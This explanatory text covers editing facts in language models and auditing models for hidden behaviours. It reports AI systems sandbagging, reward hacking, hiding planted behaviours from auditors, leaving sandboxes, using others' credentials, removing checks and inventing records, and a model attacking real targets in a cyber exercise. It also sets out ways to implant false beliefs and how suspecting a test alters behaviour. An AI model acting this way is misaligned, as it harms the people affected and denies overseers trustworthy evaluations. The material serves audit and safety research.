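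Suppose a model still gives Paris Saint-Germain as the footballer Lionel Messi's club, though he left for Inter Miami in 2023. Suppose also that each list has only two numbers, *W* has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and Messi's key is (1, 1). The current output is (2, 1), and the search finds that (2, 6) would produce "Inter Miami". If *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with the key is 1.25. Λ is the required change in output, (0, 5), divided by 1.25, which is (0, 4). The edit adds the rows (0, 0) and (1, 4) to *W*, and Messi's output becomes (2, 6). The edit is called "rank-one" because both added rows are multiples of (0.25, 1).

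The model uses the same matrix for every other subject. If a former teammate has the similar key (1, 0.9), his output moves from (2, 0.9) to (2, 5.5), almost as far as Messi's, and the model may now place him in Miami too.

In tests on 7,500 deliberately false facts, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96% of cases when the researchers rephrased the prompt. The model was right about similar subjects 75% of the time, compared with 78% before editing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that ROME's success rate fell when stricter, realistic tests replaced the usual scoring, from 96% to 74% on one set of questions and from 96% to 59% on another.

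### What happens to the consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) sorts the expected results of an edit into six kinds. The table applies them to Messi's move and gives average scores on GPT-2 XL for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once.

| What should hold after the edit | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
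| Logical consequences | Inter Miami's players include Messi | 29% |
| Facts about the new club carry over | Messi's club plays in Major League Soccer | 35% |
| Descriptions that lead to Messi work | Argentina's captain at the 2022 World Cup joined Inter Miami | 39% |
| Other names work | Leo Messi joined Inter Miami | 98% |
| Other correct answers remain | Messi has also played for Barcelona | 73% |
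| Unrelated facts about Messi remain | His date of birth | 39% |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model had known. The last row therefore shows that, after an edit, the model got most of the unrelated facts they tested about the edited subject wrong. When ROME failed on LLaMA, a larger model, LLaMA usually gave a new wrong answer or no answer, and repeated its old answer in only about a fifth of cases.

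The problem persists in newer models. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, trained three of them, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on facts such as a person's new citizenship. They could repeat the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. But when Shi asked for the head of state of that person's country, without letting the models write out any reasoning, they answered only about 30% of such questions correctly.

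Shi traced the failure to the model's internal representation of "the country she is a citizen of". Later steps use this representation from the middle layers on, where it still resembled the representation of the old country. For edits made by each of the earlier methods, replacing it with the model's own representation of the new country raised one model's accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, therefore trains the two representations to match.

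| Method | Questions that build on the new fact | Similar facts about other subjects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 26–42% |
| AlphaEdit, which avoids directions that existing knowledge uses | 46–53% | at least 93% |
| LEGIBLE | 62–71% | 46–66% |
| No edit, same questions with the original facts | 51–54% | not applicable |

LEGIBLE improves how reliably edited facts combine with others, to the point that they do so better than the model's original facts. But it still damages a third to a half of similar facts. AlphaEdit leaves those facts intact, but models edited with it correctly answer fewer questions that build on the edit. When a question described the edited subject instead of naming it, they answered only 2% to 12% correctly.

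An edited model can also reject the edit when it writes out its reasoning. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models that recalled an edited fact, labelled it "fictional" in their reasoning and returned to the old answer. Many of the edits were absurd, such as making Swedish the official language of Japan, so rejecting them was reasonable. But a model could reject a true but surprising correction in the same way, and an auditor who saw only short answers would miss it.

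### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Tracing an error in SNOMED CT to a few axioms showed the editors which axioms to consider rewriting. ROME's designers likewise located facts first, then chose which layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this approach works for individual facts, using 652 facts that the model GPT-J had learned.

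If causal tracing showed where to edit a fact, edits at a given layer should succeed best for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1%. ROME worked well at layer 6 even for facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

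A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the auditor has found where the model stores a fact. The edit may override the old fact, which could remain in the weights and reappear under another prompt. Tracing may still describe well how the model recalls facts, but it is an unreliable guide to correcting them. Placement does affect how well the model draws consequences from the new fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that spreading an edit over several layers nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of 15.5 percentage points. One reason is that a single-layer edit can supply the new fact too late for the second step.

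### Whether the task is well defined

Testing the consequences of an edit requires knowing what they should be, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody can specify them. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should make both American, both Canadian or something else. Even Messi's move to an American club doesn't settle where he lives, though it is probably in the United States.

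They also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise, since it can answer in many roles. An edit may change what it says in one role but not in another. If a model is more like a database than an agent, its developers are responsible for keeping its contents consistent.

To have definite correct answers to check against, the researchers built an artificial world with known probabilities and trained a small model on sentences about it. In that world, where someone studied affects their likely job. Suppose 80% of graduates from a school of architecture become architects, compared with 10% of other people. If an edit makes it 95% certain that a woman attended that school, the probability that she is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 76.5%.

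Every edit succeeded, but when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time. The model had just 83 million weights and the researchers used one editing method, so the figure is weak evidence about larger models. It does show that a model can score perfectly on the edited sentences and still fail almost every time on what follows from them.

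The difficulty of choosing among possible worlds is not unique to neural networks, since the taxi's four sentences allowed three revisions. But the taxi's owner can choose one and record the reason, whereas when someone edits weights, the arithmetic determines the revision without anyone choosing it. A developer can reduce the problem by listing, before the edit, which answers should change, which should stay the same and which are open. An auditor can then test the edited network against that list, as with the greenhouse specification.

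### Thousands of corrections

A model in use would need many corrections, and each one changes weights that earlier ones have already changed. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that models edited one change at a time with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit lost earlier edits and general language ability within about 2,000 edits. Making 10,000 edits together did not cause these losses.

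The researchers proved limits on how large the weights can grow. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the limit rises in proportion to their number, and if each takes them into account in the usual way, it rises with the logarithm. Their own method updates the weights after each edit to what they would have been if all the edits so far had been made together, and its limit stays constant. They report these results for Qwen3-8B:

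| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Gives it when the question is reworded | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Keeps its original output where the edit should not matter | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

Liu and colleagues present this as strong long-term performance, and the model clearly has not collapsed. But the third row is alarming, and the problem doesn't show up in either the success rate or the general knowledge score. On a different set of facts, the model kept 37% of such outputs. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links collapse to damage in the directions that dominate the weight matrices, and tests a way of protecting them over up to 20,000 edits.

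### Removing knowledge

*Unlearning* means removing a fact, such as someone's private address, without replacing it. It corresponds to the first step of the belief revision formula, which requires that the remaining beliefs not entail the fact. Deleting "the ticket office is open" from the taxi's knowledge base therefore does not remove the belief if sentences 1, 2 and 3 still entail it.

Unlearning often fails by that standard. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that models that seemed to have forgotten information under ordinary questioning revealed most of it under adversarial questioning, nearly as readily as a model that had not undergone unlearning. According to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), several studies have also recovered forgotten knowledge by training a model further on related material. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*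 (2026) describes a benchmark that checks whether the removed fact can still be deduced from the facts that remain.

Removal can also erase useful knowledge close to the removed topic. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks neglect harmless questions in this area. An auditor who checks only whether the model refuses or fails on the topic itself could approve a model that has lost that knowledge.

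### Confirming that a correction holds

Developers can retrain the model, put the correction in its prompt, or keep facts in an external store that the model consults, instead of editing individual facts. These options differ in how much an auditor can read and how much they must still test.

| Method | What the auditor can read | What the auditor still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the weights | The change in the numbers | Rewordings, consequences, similar facts and earlier edits |
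| Retraining | The training documents | The same, since training may change any weight |
| Correction in the prompt | The exact words the model receives | Whether the model follows them throughout a conversation |
| External store | The stored fact and its history | Whether the model looks the fact up and uses it |

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the regular form of a ROME edit can reveal which layer someone changed and what kind of fact they altered. This helps an auditor detect an undeclared edit, but it does not show how the edit affected the model's other answers.

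Retraining from scratch is usually too expensive a way to correct one fact, so developers train the existing model further, sometimes on thousands of synthetic documents that repeat the correction. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that such documents work best when they are consistent with one another and state the fact directly, while realism and credible sources matter much less. An auditor can read the documents, but the same technique works just as well for implanting false beliefs.

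In Cohen and colleagues' tests, a correction in the prompt did better than the weight edits, by an average of 29 percentage points on LLaMA. But *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models abandoned prompted facts under push-back more easily than facts they had learned from synthetic documents. Those facts were false, so abandoning them was partly desirable, but a user who insists on an outdated drug dose could get a model to abandon a correction in the same way.

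An external store of facts comes closest to a knowledge base. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), researchers changed facts in a structured store, and the model used the updated facts to answer multi-step questions without retraining. Stores also handle large numbers of changes better. On *WikiBigEdit* (2025), a benchmark of 500,000 questions based on real changes to the public database Wikidata, looking facts up could outperform specialised editing methods.

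The old fact is still in the weights, so the auditor has to check whether the model takes its answer from there or from the store. One way is to change the stored entry, in a test copy, to a third value that appears in neither the old fact nor the correction. If the entry lists Messi at a club invented for the test, and the model names that club and draws the right conclusions from it, the answer came from the store. The auditor should repeat the test with reworded questions and in long conversations. Even 300 varied questions without a failure would not rule out an error rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

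## Testing whether auditors can find hidden behaviour in language models

An auditor who checks a correction knows which fact to ask about. It is harder to find a behaviour that nobody has described, especially if the model has learned to deny it. To measure how well auditors do this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, keep it secret from the auditors and see whether they find it. The organisers of such an *auditing game* know what was planted, so they can count what the auditors missed, which nobody can do in an ordinary audit.

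Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025 with four teams of people. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what its developers want. Marks and colleagues taught the model this objective using documents that described the behaviour, then trained it to resist attempts to make it confess. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that later auditors have reused, in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

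Some behaviours are harder to find from outside. In December 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the results of a game about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The game compared ten detection methods, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This is unsurprising, because a sandbagging model's answers can look just like those of a weaker model performing as well as it can.

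### Fifty-six models with a secret

People can't repeat an auditing test once they have learned the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 14 hidden behaviours. One model always flatters the user. Another withholds information when a user might harm animals, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

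Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, making 56 models in total, because the researchers combined two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to confess to it. All the models in the main experiments started as Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers taught a behaviour by demonstration by training a model on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They taught it by description with 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. An automated questioner then pressed the models to confess, and another model rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing. The milder secrecy training used only the rewritten replies, as examples to imitate, while the stricter training also used the original confessions, as examples to avoid.

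The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could set the model's instructions and talk to it, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a separate model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

This scoring is generous because an audit with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. A real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

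### What the agent found

Several of the tools are black-box techniques that bypass the model's habits as an assistant. *Prefilling* forces the model to begin its reply with words the auditor chooses. *Text completion* removes the chat format and has the model continue plain text. A *scaffolded* version of a tool automates much of its use. A helper model writes many varied prompts, a program runs the audited model on all of them, and the agent receives every prompt with its result.

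| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-message writing or prefilling, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user-message writing | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which pushes the activations in a direction associated with honest replies | 22.3% |

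Detection rates varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits, but it found the bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits of one of the models with that bias. Repeating audits is an unreliable way to catch a behaviour that is found so rarely. At a rate of 1 in 16, ten independent audits would have a 48% chance of finding the bias at least once.

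The way the researchers had trained the model mattered as much as the tool.

| How the model learned its behaviour and its secrecy | White-box tools, compared with chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, milder secrecy training | 46.9% against 40.2% | 86.6% |
| Descriptions, stricter secrecy training | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations, milder secrecy training | 34.4% against 33.5% | modest gain |
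| Demonstrations, stricter secrecy training | 3.8 points lower | no more than 2.1 points above chat alone |

The white-box figures are averages over five tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles.

Scaffolded text completion probably did so well on models that had learned from descriptions because it elicits the kind of text they had trained on. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flattery is likely to write another one when it continues plain text. Whether this works depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On models that had learned from demonstrations under the stricter secrecy training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat.

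Results on the milder group may also slightly overstate how well the tools work, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 of its 28 models and included those 12 in the results.

### Why scaffolding helped and raw activations did not

The three scaffolded tools use the same techniques as the unscaffolded versions, which did no better than chat. The difference in results came from how much the agent used the techniques. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often made the model begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. The scaffolding ensured that many different prompts were tried.

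Ordinary chat rarely exposed the model that favours Anthropic researchers, because the agent had no reason to mention Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped. When the scaffolded tool made the model write user messages, some of the messages came from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 14 of 16 audits of a model trained on demonstrations, and in 15 of 16 audits of one trained on descriptions.

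White-box tools produce a lot of output, and the agent has to find what matters in it. The sparse autoencoder tool ran the model on 50 prompts and took the 50 strongest features at every token, which would give 250,000 feature labels if each prompt had 100 tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter this output in several stages to make it useful, for example by keeping only the tokens whose features shared a theme.

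Thinking of the right hypothesis is much harder than checking it against evidence, and even a relevant label may not suggest it. One model cheats on programming problems it can't solve by writing code that returns the expected test results and presenting it as a full solution. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were related to the cheating. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

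The labels did help with the bias against AI regulation. Features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific policies, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 audits, up from 1. This gives only limited support for white-box access, because scaffolded prefilling found the same bias in 15 of 16 audits without looking inside the model, and the model was one of the 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools.

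Some tools made the audits worse by misleading the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. They identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without the summaries, but identified the one that cares about animals in only 37, compared with 60. An audit team could avoid this trade-off by running audits with and without the summaries separately and pooling the results.

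Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the scaffolding matters as much as the technique it supports, though they say this may change as agents become more capable. Their results are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to turn activations into findings than of what activations contain.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

Once auditors have found a behaviour, they need to know what causes it. Karvonen and colleagues, whose study included the function with misleading parameter names, judged an explanation by whether it helped someone predict what the model would do after a change to its prompt. They scored each predictor by how often it rated a true claim about such a change above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

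| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

The tools made almost no difference for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions did change Opus's answers, mostly by making it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

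In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and when the investigators changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing it. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned famous streamers. With these descriptions, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference, although it had identified the default as the source of the name without them.

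This is a fair way to test an explanation because it rewards correct predictions about the system, regardless of how the explanation is written or how convincing it sounds. One could score a rule trace in the same way. In the meningitis consultation described earlier, MYCIN's rule 543 failed because the patient was not taking steroids. A reader with the trace can predict that MYCIN would have considered *E. coli* if the patient had been taking them, because the rule's other conditions held. But the reader couldn't predict from the trace what MYCIN would have concluded if the patient had been a compromised host. The trace shows that rule 343 would no longer apply, but not which rules would apply instead. Even a perfectly faithful trace would therefore leave some questions unanswered, which would lower its score.

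The comparison with a predictor who has no explanation is just as important. If the greenhouse is at 34 °C, most people would guess that cooling it to 20 °C would keep the vents shut, and an accurate trace would add nothing to that guess. A tool that fails to improve predictions may be giving correct information that the reader already had. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of the clues in the descriptions of activations were redundant in this way.

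Two features of the test limit what an auditor can learn from it. Karvonen and colleagues investigated only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of replies, while the behaviour an auditor most fears may occur in one reply in a hundred thousand. They also kept mainly claims about a concrete cause that someone could change in the prompt. Anyone able to run the model can settle such claims by making the change, without a tool that reads activations. These tools would be most valuable where no clean experiment is possible, and their poor results in this test are a reason to distrust them in those cases too.

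### Planted and natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues think such tools helped in some auditing games because planted behaviours leave unusual traces. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active as the model begins its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. But Gemma misread the function because of the names "max" and "min", which were in the prompt, so the activations contained nothing unusual.

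In that respect planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, but they can also be harder to find because researchers train the model to hide them. Gemma's mistake about the function was not hidden, and a programmer would have found it by running the code. The natural behaviours that matter most to an auditor may be hard to find for both reasons, because their cause leaves no unusual trace and the model has some incentive to hide them. No known game reproduces this combination well.

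Defenders of white-box tools reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which an auditor can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this claim on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data had paired translated questions with replies in the original language. The researchers described each behaviour to two Claude models that had finished training before the cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

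The result rests on only four cases, and the description already told the models which behaviour to explain. It therefore doesn't apply to searches where the behaviour is unknown, as in AuditBench. An auditor there may also find real quirks that weren't planted. Llama had some before the researchers trained it, and an agent that reported one of these instead of the planted quirk would have been marked wrong.

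### When the model suspects a test

A greenhouse controller opens the vents at 34 °C whether the reading comes from a hot afternoon or an auditor. If it had a rule that applied only during audits, the auditor could read that rule. A language model can detect signs of a test in its prompt and behave differently, but it has no such rule for the auditor to read. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*.

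Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than its recent predecessors that it suspected it was being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Developers can also monitor models in real use, but that is getting harder too. They typically have one AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In May, the institute warned that oversight could weaken, in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews and introduced in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December several of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

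Counting how often a model says it suspects a test doesn't show how often the suspicion changes its behaviour. The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

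A model may also mistakenly believe it is in a test, or correctly recognise a test but misjudge the consequences of its actions. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

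When researchers recreated the exercise, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because an auditor who excused every such case would have excused this one. The advice doesn't help with good behaviour that appears only because the model suspects a test.

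### What auditors have reported in system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and tests. Some cards now include findings from the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 describe using interpretability tools on questions whose answers nobody can check independently, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so, and therefore hedge most of the examples.

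For the Mythos 5.2 card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, but objects that the card gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

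The objection is good, especially because descriptions of activations rarely state causes. A judge reading similar output would have to infer the connection. Auditors could get better evidence from an experiment, running pairs of scenarios that differ only in how artificial they look. If a model broke the rules in 3% of the artificial scenarios and 9% of the realistic ones, the artificial tests would understate the rate of rule-breaking by a factor of three.

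Without such pairs, an improvement is hard to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. The table shows the results, as reported by Help Net Security, beside the awareness scores.

| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Awareness of a test connected to a choice |
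|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 could have done better than Mythos 5.1 because it was better at spotting the test. Opus 5.5 is evidence against this explanation, since it stayed in the sandbox almost as reliably as Mythos 5.2 but scored about the same for awareness as Mythos 5.1. That evidence is weak because the two columns come from different tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion Mythos 5.2 voices makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

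### How much a clean audit is worth

A checker like ONCOCIN's can list every combination of the conditions in a small set of rules and report the ones that no rule covers. Nobody can list every conversation with a language model, so an auditor can't show that they have found every fault. OpenAI gives its auditor agents a lot of computing time to search for misbehaviour. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that got in their way, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI turns gaps that these searches expose into fixed tests that check later models for the known faults.

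Auditing games can at least show how much to read into a search that finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a certain hidden behaviour, and an audit fails to find it. If the method would have caught it 87% of the time, as scaffolded text completion did on some of the AuditBench models, the chance falls to about 3%:

(0.2 × 0.13) / (0.2 × 0.13 + 0.8) ≈ 0.03

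If the method would have caught it only 22% of the time, the average for the hardest AuditBench models, the chance falls only to about 16%. A clean report then offers hardly any reassurance, whereas it offers strong reassurance at the higher detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, so an auditor can't yet say which detection rate to use.

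Developers therefore have reason not to rely on audits alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes and how the company trained the models. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that the company is making its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal work, and plans to maintain several lines of argument in parallel.

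New events can still make all of them out of date. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests.
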